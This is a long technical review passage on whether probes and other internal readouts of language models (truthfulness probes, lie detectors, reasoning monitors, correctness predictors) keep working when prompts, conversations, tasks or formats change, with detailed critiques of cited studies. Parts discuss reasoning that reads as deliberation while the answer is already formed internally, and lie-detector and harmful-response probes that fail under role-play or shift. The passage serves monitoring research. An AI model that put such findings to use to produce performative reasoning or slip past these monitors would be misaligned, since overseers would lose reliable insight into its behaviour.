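Noël's 36 wrappers produced a range of correlations with size that includes the results of two earlier studies, one by Chaudhary and colleagues and the other by Manek. One of those studies found a positive correlation and the other a negative one. Noël cites them to answer a possible objection, that he created the problem by writing unusually varied wrappers and that the range would have little bearing on real studies if nobody would use the extreme ones in practice.

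That reply is weaker than it looks because almost any published correlation would fall within a range as wide as −0.99 to +0.94. The two studies also used different models. The wrappers are better evidence because a private chat, a production API and an agent doing a job are all ordinary descriptions of deployment, and a careful researcher could choose any of them.

The wrappers describe different kinds of deployment, and a model might reasonably represent a private chat differently from an automated request. Part of the variation may therefore come from the breadth of the concept "deployment". Thirty-six close paraphrases would probably have produced a smaller wrapper component, and Noël acknowledges that its size is specific to this design. A study should sample its prompts from the range its conclusion is meant to cover.

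### What carries over to reasoning readouts

Cox and colleagues also used a difference between two averages as their steering direction. Their two groups differ in the answer the model went on to give, so the contrast does not come from a framing the researchers wrote. But the parity experiment suggests that the shared template could still influence the direction. The test therefore applies to their method too, though figures such as 0.8% and nine wrappers do not.

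The object of measurement usually changes too, because a reasoning readout often compares questions, or points in a response, within one model. The formula for $E\rho^2$ still applies if $\sigma_m^2$ becomes the variance between questions. Suppose a new prompt adds 2 to the answer-preference score δ for every question. The ranking of the questions stays the same, so $E\rho^2$ is unaffected, but scores between −2 and 0 become positive, which changes the favoured answer for those questions. Researchers therefore need Φ if they use δ to decide which answer a model favours, but can use $E\rho^2$ if they only rank questions.

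As a control, a researcher can also shuffle the "yes" and "no" labels between runs, rebuild the direction from the shuffled labels and score it in the same way. This control is needed because even unrelated directions changed a non-negligible share of answers in the steering tests of Cox and colleagues.

### Truthfulness when the wording is unfamiliar

Researchers have tested truthfulness readouts, which separate true statements from false ones, under rewording more than they have tested reasoning readouts. Most of these tests apply a probe trained on the original text to reworded text, so if the probe fails, it is unclear whether the information was lost. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training new probes on the altered text and testing them on text altered in the same way.

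They altered the statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar a statement had become, they used its perplexity, which for $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(u_i\mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For OLMo, whose training data is public, perplexity agreed closely with how often the statements' word sequences appeared in that data.

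Across ten open-weight models and four datasets, the experiment compared linear probes, small neural networks and P(True), a score based on the probabilities that the model gives to the answers "true" and "false". On simple statements in their original form, all three reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. Performance fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True), so using answer probabilities instead of hidden states did not prevent the decline.

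With the neural-network probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had one of the steepest declines (−1.53), while Gemma-3 4B barely declined (−0.07). For one dataset, the general-knowledge test MMLU, keeping only questions that the model normally answers correctly raised the scores but did not make the decline less steep.

The size of these slopes is hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with a single predictor a fully standardised slope can't go below −1. They also report slopes of −1.76 and −0.53, in different comparisons, for what appears to be the same probe, model and dataset. The downward trend is more reliable than comparisons of how steep it is.

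The alterations themselves may explain the decline, which Haller and colleagues take as evidence that the model's knowledge is fragile. Enough typos make a statement hard for anyone to read, and machine translation can change whether a statement is true. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that many of their alterations are unlike normal use, and that natural paraphrases with the same meaning are hard to produce automatically.

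Negation was an exception in that it did not make the statements less familiar, and a newly trained neural-network probe separated them as well as before. Earlier work had found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found the same for medical questions. Together, these results suggest that the information survives negation but can no longer be read along the direction learned from ordinary statements.

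Natural paraphrases have given very different results, even with questions from the same source. Both of the following 2026 studies used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions:

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) | The question: new words, new sentence structure, or translation into another language and back | AUROC of an honesty direction fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 |
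| *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) | The answer: an added opening such as "Simply put" | Performance of a correctness readout fell by 7.2% on new questions |

The gap is likely due in part to how much the prompt changed, since a short opening leaves the answer itself untouched. The first study, unlike the second, also fine-tuned its models on incorrect answers. It applied the original direction without retraining, so the information may still have been there despite the near-chance results.

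*The Confidence Manifold* also reports that correctness caused about 17 times as much variation as the choice of opening. The drop on new questions is a fairer figure than this ratio, because the researchers measured the ratio within dimensions they had selected for separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

How much an instruction disturbs a probe also depends on the type of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* applied probes trained without an instruction to prompts that asked the model to judge correctness. Probes for arithmetic statements got somewhat worse, while several probes for factual statements got much worse. This is mildly encouraging for using probes to measure calculation, although the test had the model judge finished sums rather than work them out.

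### Reversing what a statement claims

Paraphrasing a statement should leave a truthfulness readout unchanged, but inserting "not" should reverse it. If a probe's readout stays the same after the negation, the probe is probably responding to the topic of the sentence instead of its claim.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from 2022, builds on this idea and needs no labels. It appends "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trains a linear probe to give the two versions scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

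$$L=\big(p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\big)^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2$$

The first term makes the scores add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Swapping the two scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can find a consistent contrast but can't identify which side is true.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested how such probes respond to reversed statements. They used pairs of one harmful and one safe claim, such as a stereotype about women and a statement that contradicts it. Each pair gives four scores: $s_Y$ and $s_N$ for the safe claim followed by "Yes" and "No", and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ for the harmful one. Accepting the safe claim should go with rejecting the harmful one, so $s_Y$ should be close to $h_N$, and $s_N$ close to $h_Y$. Two measures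 check this:

$$PC=\tfrac12\big[(s_Y-h_N)^2+(s_N-h_Y)^2\big]\cdot\mathrm{sign}(s_Y-h_Y)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(h_N-s_N)$$

$$CI=s_Yh_Y+s_Nh_N$$

Polar Consistency (PC) is near zero when the scores match as they should, and negative when the preferred claim changes with the suffix. The Contradiction Index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both claims or rejects both. The paper gives these simulated examples:

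| Pattern | $s_Y$ | $s_N$ | $h_Y$ | $h_N$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe claim | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful claim | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The first two rows have nearly the same values, although they favour opposite claims. Both measures capture only consistency, so a researcher needs labels to find out what the probe is consistent about. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input also has a PC of zero, but its CI of 0.5 distinguishes it.

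Sadiekh and colleagues trained probes on every layer of 16 models, using three datasets of roughly 1,250 statements each. In the first dataset, every pair of statements differed by a negation. The second mixed negated pairs with independently worded opposites, and the third, a control, replaced each "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". For models with at least two billion parameters, changing how the opposition was worded changed PC by only 0.030 and CI by only 0.073 on average, while replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322.

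The probes therefore respond to "not" rather than treating it as just another string. But a probe that detected only the presence of "not" would also give opposite scores to the two claims in a negated pair and do well on both measures. Two features of the study count against this explanation. "Not" appears about equally often in the harmful and safe statements, so such a probe would separate them with near 50% accuracy, and the analysis kept only layers that reached at least 62.5%. The mixed dataset also includes opposites that don't rely on negation. However, the conclusion covers only the layers that passed the accuracy filter, which were only about half of those in the larger models.

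### Readouts that change during a conversation

A prompt can also change gradually, as a conversation adds text before each new question. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B as it processed the word "Yes" or "No" after a question. The regression learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For each set of questions, they then added up the difference between its outputs $\phi$ for the factual answer $a^+$ and the non-factual answer $a^-$:

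$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

A negative margin means that the direction now ranks the non-factual answers as more factual.

The margin on basic science questions became negative after a short exchange in which the user announced an "opposite day" and the model's replies included two deliberately false answers. The model's accuracy on these questions also fell from 99% to 12%, so the first direction may have tracked the answer that suited the conversation instead of the facts. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, which forced the regression to find a direction that kept its meaning in that setting.

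Even the improved direction failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%.

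Most of these conversations came from other sources, and the researchers inserted them before the question. A conversation that Gemma produced itself had a similar effect. When the script was an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side being argued. Science-fiction stories changed the margin much less. Lampinen and colleagues think the readout follows the role the model is playing, and they doubt that its underlying knowledge changes. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and small in the 4-billion one, so a readout that looks stable in a small model may not be stable in a larger one.

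These conversations change more than the prompt, because they can also change which answer the model is supposed to give. A readout meant to predict the model's next answer should change with the role, but one meant to track the truth should not. The evidence covers only a few conversations. The researchers also read the states after the answer had appeared, so the results don't show how a readout taken before the answer would behave.

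The token at which researchers read the state can matter as much as the role the model plays. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a truthfulness probe on models playing characters who hold false beliefs. The probe scored 0.628 at the last token of the statement, which the paper describes as close to chance. The same type of probe scored 0.900 at the marker that ends the model's turn. A failure under a new prompt may therefore be limited to one token position, so researchers have reason to check others before concluding that the information is gone.

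### A measure that held up

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, report a measure that changes little with the prompt, but it does not read internal states. It estimates how much written reasoning a model needs to solve a type of problem. The researchers let a model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, cut the text off at a series of shorter lengths, and made the model answer from each partial text. The measure is then one minus the average accuracy over these token budgets $b$, on a logarithmic scale:

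$$C=1-\frac{1}{\log b_{\max}-\log b_{\min}}\int_{\log b_{\min}}^{\log b_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(b)\;d(\log b)$$

In an invented example, accuracy is 0.2 at 1,000 tokens, 0.6 at 4,000 and 1.0 at 16,000. The two intervals have equal length on a logarithmic scale, and their average accuracies are 0.4 and 0.8. The overall average is 0.6, so the complexity is 0.4.

Wu and colleagues ranked 12 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list, under a default prompt and five variants. The variants removed the request to reason step by step, asked for brevity, changed the text that told the model to continue, or changed the answer format. The rankings under different prompts had a mean correlation of 0.913, averaged over five open-weight models. The lowest correlation, 0.811, came from asking for list answers with one item per line.

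Simpler measures did almost as well. Ranking the tasks by the length of the model's reasoning gave a mean correlation of 0.875, and under the new answer format its correlation was 0.892, higher than that of LLM Complexity. A stable ranking is also easier to get here than with a readout of a single response, because the tasks differ widely in difficulty and averaging cancels out much of the variation between individual responses. Each accuracy is an average over 32 problems, and the measure averages these accuracies over many token budgets. The tests changed the instructions but not the wording of the problems.

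## Changing the task family

If a readout changes on a new kind of problem, it may have stopped working, or the model may solve the new problems differently. The parity experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities for hidden-state readouts, because its transfer test left out the comparison task.

How much the new task differs from the training task also matters. Researchers might test a probe trained on trivia with other factual questions, simple sums, or multi-step word problems, and success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the next.

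### From trivia to word problems

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tried all of these steps with one direction per model. They wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, so they used the hidden state at the question's last token, before the model had written anything. The direction was the average state for questions the model went on to get right, minus the average for those it got wrong. They computed it on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it to five other sets without retraining. The ranges below cover six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

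| Test set | What it asks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | General trivia | 0.73–0.83 |
| Cities | The country a city belongs to | 0.73–0.88 |
| Notable people | A person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 |
| Medals | The country that won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums | For example, 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction seems to capture something about the model as well as the topic of the question. The researchers compared it with a predictor trained on embeddings of the question text, which contain no information about the model's hidden states. This predictor outperformed the direction on new trivia questions for five of the six models, but the direction did better in 23 of 24 comparisons on the other factual sets and the simple sums.

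The direction was close to useless on GSM8K. It ranked simple sums about as well as it ranked cities, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are too broad in describing this as a failure on arithmetic. GSM8K problems, unlike the sums, need several steps, and the models seem to have answered them with little or no written working. Llama 3.1 8B got only 13% right, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports 85% for the instruction-tuned version when it reasons in writing and 9% when it has to answer directly. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems that a model solves by writing out the steps.

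As with a reworded prompt, the failure may mean either that the hidden state contains no information about whether the model will succeed, for example because success depends on later calculations, or that the information lies along a different direction.

Training a new direction on GSM8K and testing it on other GSM8K problems distinguishes between these interpretations, and the study's appendix reports the results. The classifier's accuracy was 0.50 for every model with the trivia direction, but 0.65 to 0.67 with a direction trained on GSM8K. That is not far below the 0.67 to 0.75 that the trivia direction achieved on trivia. These must be balanced accuracies, which give right and wrong answers equal weight, because the models failed most of the problems and always predicting failure would otherwise score well above 0.50. A misplaced threshold could by itself produce an accuracy of 0.50,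 but the low AUROC shows that the trivia direction's ranking was also poor. Layer choice explains only part of this failure, since the trivia direction's AUROC was just 0.55 to 0.68 even at the best layer for GSM8K.

So some information is present along a different direction, but it may not be the kind that the trivia direction picks up. A direction trained on GSM8K could simply detect which problems are hard for any model, perhaps from the number of quantities they mention. To test this, researchers could train the text-only predictor on GSM8K too and see whether it does equally well. They could also train one direction on trivia and GSM8K together, then test it on a different collection of word problems. If it worked there, trivia and word problems would share a direction that training on trivia alone doesn't find.

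The trivia direction may measure how familiar a fact is. Questions to which some models replied "I don't know" scored at the far negative end, below questions that the models answered wrongly. Among correct answers about birth years, some of the highest scores were for Darwin and Einstein. A measure of familiarity could plausibly extend to small sums, but it would be little help with a word problem about clips sold in April and May.

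### Twenty-five tasks against each other

Training only on GSM8K and testing on five other datasets makes it hard to tell whether GSM8K is an exception. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* covers every pairing of 25 tasks in two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Unlike the GSM8K probes, its probes predict whether a hidden state from written reasoning recovers the right answer when copied into a run where the model answers directly.

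The label comes from patching, in which the researchers replaced the state at the last token of the direct prompt with a saved state from the same layer, then let the model continue. They labelled each saved state "recovering" if the answer was now correct and "failed" otherwise. Because decoding was greedy and the prompt was unchanged, any change in the answer must come from the replaced state.

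They fitted one probe per task and applied it to the other 24, which gives a 25 by 25 matrix with 600 pairs of different tasks. They also sorted the tasks into six types of reasoning: arithmetic, logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic. The average AUROC falls as the tasks become less alike:

| Probe tested on | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
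| A different task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

In each model, 587 of the 600 pairs scored above 0.5. The difference between same-type and different-type pairs is unlikely to be luck. The researchers shuffled the types among the tasks 100,000 times, and no shuffle gave a difference as large. Control probes that could learn only how often patching succeeds at each position scored about 0.52 and 0.51 when transferred, so position explains little of the result.

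Probes again transferred less well between arithmetic and the other task types. For LLaMA, probes trained on arithmetic scored 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types, and probes trained on the other types scored 0.55 to 0.63 on arithmetic. Transfer among the five remaining types gave 0.62 to 0.75. The paper suggests that arithmetic needs multi-step computation whose structure doesn't extend to the other tasks. But the three arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numerical answers, while the others are answered with a letter or one of two words. The weak transfer could therefore come from the answer format, and rewriting the arithmetic questions as multiple choice would test this.

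The label may also mean slightly different things in different tasks. If patching makes the model guess, the guess is right about half the time on a question with two possible answers but almost never when the answer is a number, and each right guess counts as a recovery. In Qwen, 46% of states counted as recovering on two-answer tasks and 22% on the rest, and the probes on two-answer tasks were weaker on average. Asking each multiple-choice question twice with the options in a different order, and counting a state as recovering only if the patched model is right both times, would remove many of the lucky guesses.

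### What an AUROC of 0.65 permits

An average AUROC of 0.65 across 508 pairs of tasks is good evidence that the tasks share some information. How useful it is depends on how the scores will be used.

Suppose the scores of recovering and failed states follow bell curves with the same spread, and that 17% of states are recovering, as in LLaMA. Then the two AUROCs give:

| | AUROC 0.65 | AUROC 0.84 |
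|---|---|---|
| Share of recovering states in the top-scoring tenth | 33% | 64% |
| Share of failed states flagged when catching 80% of recovering ones | 62% | 29% |

At 0.65, the top tenth contains about twice as many recovering states as a random selection. This could help a researcher decide which states to patch first, since each patch takes a separate run of the model. It would not justify a decision about any single state, because two thirds of the top tenth are failures. For example, stopping the model's reasoning whenever the score passed a threshold would usually stop it at a state that doesn't give the right answer.

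Averaging the scores of many states from one response helps less than averaging independent measurements, because states from the same reasoning are similar and have similar errors. The 0.65 figure is also an average over pairs that range from near chance to much better. A researcher needs labelled examples from the new task to tell where their pair falls in that range, and could use those examples to train a better probe.

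### Directions that help only one question

The study also tested whether recovering and failed states could be used to change a direct answer. For each question, the researchers averaged the recovering states to get $c^{+}$ and the failed states to get $c^{-}$, and formed the direction

$$d\propto c^{+}-0.5\,c^{-}$$

They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt until it pointed along $d$, keeping its length the same, and let the model answer. The average accuracy over the 25 tasks was:

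| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The rotated runs needed 19 tokens per question on average, compared with about 200 or more for written reasoning. However, rotation can't be used to answer new questions, because building $d$ requires the correct answer. Using the correct answer also gives rotation an advantage over written reasoning. In LLaMA, 96% of questions had at least one recovering state, so picking states by checking the answer would give 96% accuracy by definition. Less obviously, much of the effect survives when many such states are averaged. Rotating towards the failed average, which comes from the same written reasoning, lowered LLaMA's accuracy to 9%.

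The task averages gave no improvement, even on the questions used to build them. A probe can therefore recognise recovering states across tasks even though no common direction produces correct answers. This may be because most of what makes a state recovering is specific to the question, such as the answer or an intermediate result, while the probe detects a weaker, shared sign that the state contains such a result. But a full rotation towards the task average also discards any information about the question in the original state's direction, so a smaller push along a shared direction might do better.

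### Code in another language or from another benchmark

Programming tasks allow smaller changes, because the same problem can be solved in several programming languages. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge with "Yes" or "No" whether each one was correct. The researchers ran the programs on test cases to get the true labels. They tried to predict both whether each program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. The models' balanced accuracy as judges was only 57% to 74%, so it would be useful to know when to trust a verdict.

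They compared six methods. Confidence uses the probability of "Yes" or of the chosen verdict, and needs almost no fitting. An ordinary linear probe reads the whole hidden state. LAT projects the state onto a direction that separates passing from failing programs, and EigenScore measures how similar the hidden states of several attempts at the same problem are. The other two methods first find a part of the hidden state, described by six numbers, that controls the verdict. Copying this part from one program's run into another's should make the second run give the first run's verdict. Counterfactual simulation makes such copies and measures their effect, while a value probe reads the six numbers directly.

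For the shift in language, the researchers trained on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested on programs for new problems, either in the same language or in the other two. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the methods:

| Model and method | Program correct: same language | Other language | Verdict correct: same language | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
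| Qwen3-Coder, linear probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss, linear probe | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

When the task family changed, the score for confidence hardly moved, but it had started below the linear probes' scores. The linear probes lost 0.09 to 0.17, which removed their whole advantage over confidence for gpt-oss programs. The value probe lost least on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, where it led the best method that doesn't use the verdict-controlling part by 0.042 ± 0.021. It had no such lead on program correctness or on gpt-oss. In some layers of gpt-oss, the six numbers almost always controlled the verdict but predicted its correctness no better than six random dimensions, so the part of a model's state that determines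 an answer may not be what makes the answer reliable.

The other shift was between the benchmarks LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The linear probe for Qwen3-Coder's programs scored 0.84 on LiveCodeBench and 0.66 after transfer to BigCodeBench. Most of this drop came from the difficulty of the new benchmark. A probe trained on BigCodeBench scored only 0.69 there, so the change of training data accounts for only about 0.03. In the opposite direction, the transferred probe scored 0.70 on LiveCodeBench, 0.14 below the probe trained there. For verdicts, the same model's linear probe scored 0.48 after transfer to BigCodeBench, compared with 0.64 for one trained there.

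Even the good AUROCs partly reflect how hard each problem is for the model, which is easier to detect than whether a particular program is correct. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem, and the AUROC pools all of them. Suppose nine of ten programs pass on an easy problem and one of ten passes on a hard problem. A score that gives every program the average pass rate for its problem can't distinguish two programs for the same problem, so its AUROC within each problem is 0.5, yet its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Campos and colleagues found this pattern for program correctness after a change of language, with pooled AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 but only 0.58 to 0.64 within problems. The good AUROCs after the change therefore come largely from recognising problems on which the model tends to fail. This helps in deciding which problems need more testing, but much less in choosing among several programs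 for one problem.

### Early answers on easy and hard questions

A reading can also change because the model's behaviour changes. Boppana and colleagues compared two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of the general-knowledge test MMLU) and GPQA Diamond (a harder science test). At each stage of the model's reasoning, they predicted its final answer using a probe, forced answering, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model that read only the reasoning written so far and could reply that the reasoning did not yet indicate an answer.

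On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering often gave the final answer from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor identified it later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% before the model wrote that it needed to recall the term. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning only that the text reads like deliberation when the answer is already available internally. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

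To summarise the difference, the researchers compared how fast the accuracy of each internal method and of the monitor rose during a response. A large value means that the two curves rose at very different rates:

| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
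| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS. A value near zero means only that the curves rise at similar rates, so there can still be a constant gap between them. On GPQA Diamond, the probe and forced answering did stay somewhat ahead of the monitor.

The probe's low early accuracy on GPQA Diamond was probably not a transfer failure, even though the probe was trained only on MMLU questions. Forced answering, which requires no probe training, showed the same pattern, and further training on 20 GPQA questions hardly improved the probe. The probe's accuracy also rose as the reasoning continued, which shows that it could decode answers to these questions once the model had formed them.

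The type of probe mattered more than the training questions did. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe that combined the states of all tokens so far averaged 88% accuracy over a response. Linear probes on a single token never exceeded 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. A researcher using only single-token probes would have missed the early answers even on the easy test.

The model also changed its preferred answer partway through some responses. On a question about Python 3, the probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2 until step 38, when DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the difference between the versions and the probe switched. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or reported a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others, so they tend to occur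 in responses with real uncertainty. But they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's output, and the results changed a good deal with the size of the window that the researchers searched.

The two tests differ in more than difficulty, since MMLU-Redux relies more on recall and GPQA Diamond more on multi-step reasoning. Comparing models of different sizes on the same questions avoids this problem. On MMLU-Redux, the final answer could be predicted less accurately at the start for smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter version began near chance. How early an answer forms seems to depend on how hard the question is for the model.

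Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found a similar decline in mathematics without using a trained probe. They let three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models reason in 11 languages, cut the reasoning off at regular points, and asked for a numerical answer. The problems came from two translated sets, one of grade-school problems (MGSM) and one from a mathematics competition (AIME).

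A correct answer from partial reasoning is less interesting if that reasoning already contains it. For the fraction $r$ of the reasoning that the model can see, let $a(r)$ be the accuracy and $g(r)$ the share of the correct cases in which the right answer has already appeared in the text. The score counts only the remaining cases:

$$\mathrm{LRS}=\int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr$$

If accuracy is 0.6 halfway through the reasoning and the answer has already appeared in 30% of the correct cases, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The English results were:

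| Model size | Score, MGSM | Score, AIME | Correct answers given before they appeared, MGSM | The same, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.03 | 73% | 30% |
| 14B | 0.44 | 0.04 | 75% | 33% |
| 32B | 0.53 | 0.06 | 71% | 33% |

The score alone exaggerates the change in timing because it also falls when a model solves fewer problems. To remove much of this exaggeration, the last two columns divide the score by the area under the accuracy curve, a calculation made for this report. They show that correct answers on AIME were also less likely to come before the answer appeared in the text.

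Early answers can also become rare when only the language changes. On the same MGSM problems, the 7B model scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili. Memorisation may inflate these figures. Liu and colleagues found signs of it but conclude that early answers are still evident without memorisation in languages with plenty of training data.

Neither study shows that harder tasks always delay an answer. In the parity experiment, the model's preference settled earliest on the comparison task, the only version where it made mistakes. The timing may depend on whether the model can make a good first guess, which it probably could on the comparison task but can't on an AIME problem.

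### Telling a failed readout from a different process

A low reading on a new task is ambiguous until a researcher has checked the readout on that task. As with GSM8K, the most direct check is to train a new probe on the new task. The new probe's score on held-out questions is the right standard for judging transfer, rather than the old probe's score on the old task.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe's ranking is partly reversed, so its output still contains some information. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, give an extreme example from the detection of harmful responses. For Gemma-4-12B, a probe trained on one dataset had an AUROC of 0.31 on another. The researchers then trained a second classifier on the new dataset, using only the way the old probe's output changed over the prompt and the reasoning. This classifier reached 0.93,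 so the old probe's output did contain the information needed to detect harmful responses.

Forced answering provides a second check because it needs no training, but it can fail too. An interrupted model might have narrowed an AIME answer down to a few candidates and still produce the wrong number, whereas the same partial progress on a multiple-choice question would often yield the right letter. It is therefore important to test every readout at the end of the reasoning, when the answer should be available. For a problem that the model eventually solves, the combined results suggest:

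| Old probe | New probe | Forced answering | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails throughout | Works early | Works early | The old direction doesn't carry over |
| Fails throughout | Fails throughout | Works early | The probe type, layer or token position is wrong |
| Works only late | Works only late | Works only late | The answer forms later on this task |
| Fails throughout | Fails throughout | Fails even at the end | The readouts don't work on this task |

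The third pattern is what we would expect if the model reasoned differently, but that explanation needs support from an experiment that changes the difficulty and little else. A researcher could use one template for sums of two, four and eight numbers, keep the answer format the same, and include only problems that the model solves. If the answer becomes readable later as the sums get longer, neither a change of format nor a lower success rate can explain the delay.

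Changing numbers in the written reasoning, as Scalena and colleagues did on competition problems, tests the same claim without a probe. Making these changes at matched points in easy and hard problems would show whether the written steps matter more when the answer becomes readable to a probe later in the reasoning.

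## Ruling out format, length and position

A probe that detects only layout or length can still pass a transfer test if the new prompts share that layout or typical length with the old ones. A format confound is a surface feature of the prompt that varies with the label the probe is meant to predict. Length and position can also vary with the label. The checks for all three are best run in order of effort, starting with those that need no new data.

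### Predicting the dataset from the same states

The cheapest check is to train a second probe on the same hidden states to predict which dataset each question came from. Sahoo and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B and three types of reasoning: deductive (working out what must follow), inductive (generalising from examples) and abductive (choosing the best explanation). They took 250 questions of each type, and each type came from one benchmark:

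| Type | Benchmark | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI | 2 | 91.2% |

At layer 32 of 40, the dataset probe and the reasoning-type probe both reached 100% accuracy. The results had to match because each dataset corresponded to one reasoning type, so both probes were trained to separate the same three groups. A dataset probe adds information only when datasets and reasoning types don't match one to one, for instance when each benchmark contains several types of reasoning.

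Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format by residualisation. For each of the 5,120 numbers in the hidden state, they fitted a regression on the dataset, the number of options and the response length, then subtracted its prediction. A new probe on the residuals was right about 33.5% of the time, with chance at 33.3%. On this basis, they attribute all of the original probe's accuracy to format.

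The drop to chance doesn't support that conclusion, because it would have happened whatever the cause of the separation. Regressing on the dataset subtracts each dataset's average state. Suppose the model does reason in three different ways, and one number in its hidden state averages 5 on deductive questions, 2 on inductive ones and −1 on abductive ones. Each type is one dataset, so the subtraction makes all three averages 0, removing the reasoning signal along with the format. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that if every class has the same average state, and only then, no linear classifier can achieve a lower training loss than one that ignores the state.

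The design therefore can't distinguish format from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and they suggest regressing out only option count and response length. But that would leave the differences in topic and vocabulary between LogiQA and ARC. The probe was still nearly perfect when they compared only these two benchmarks, which both have four options, but this result is just as ambiguous.

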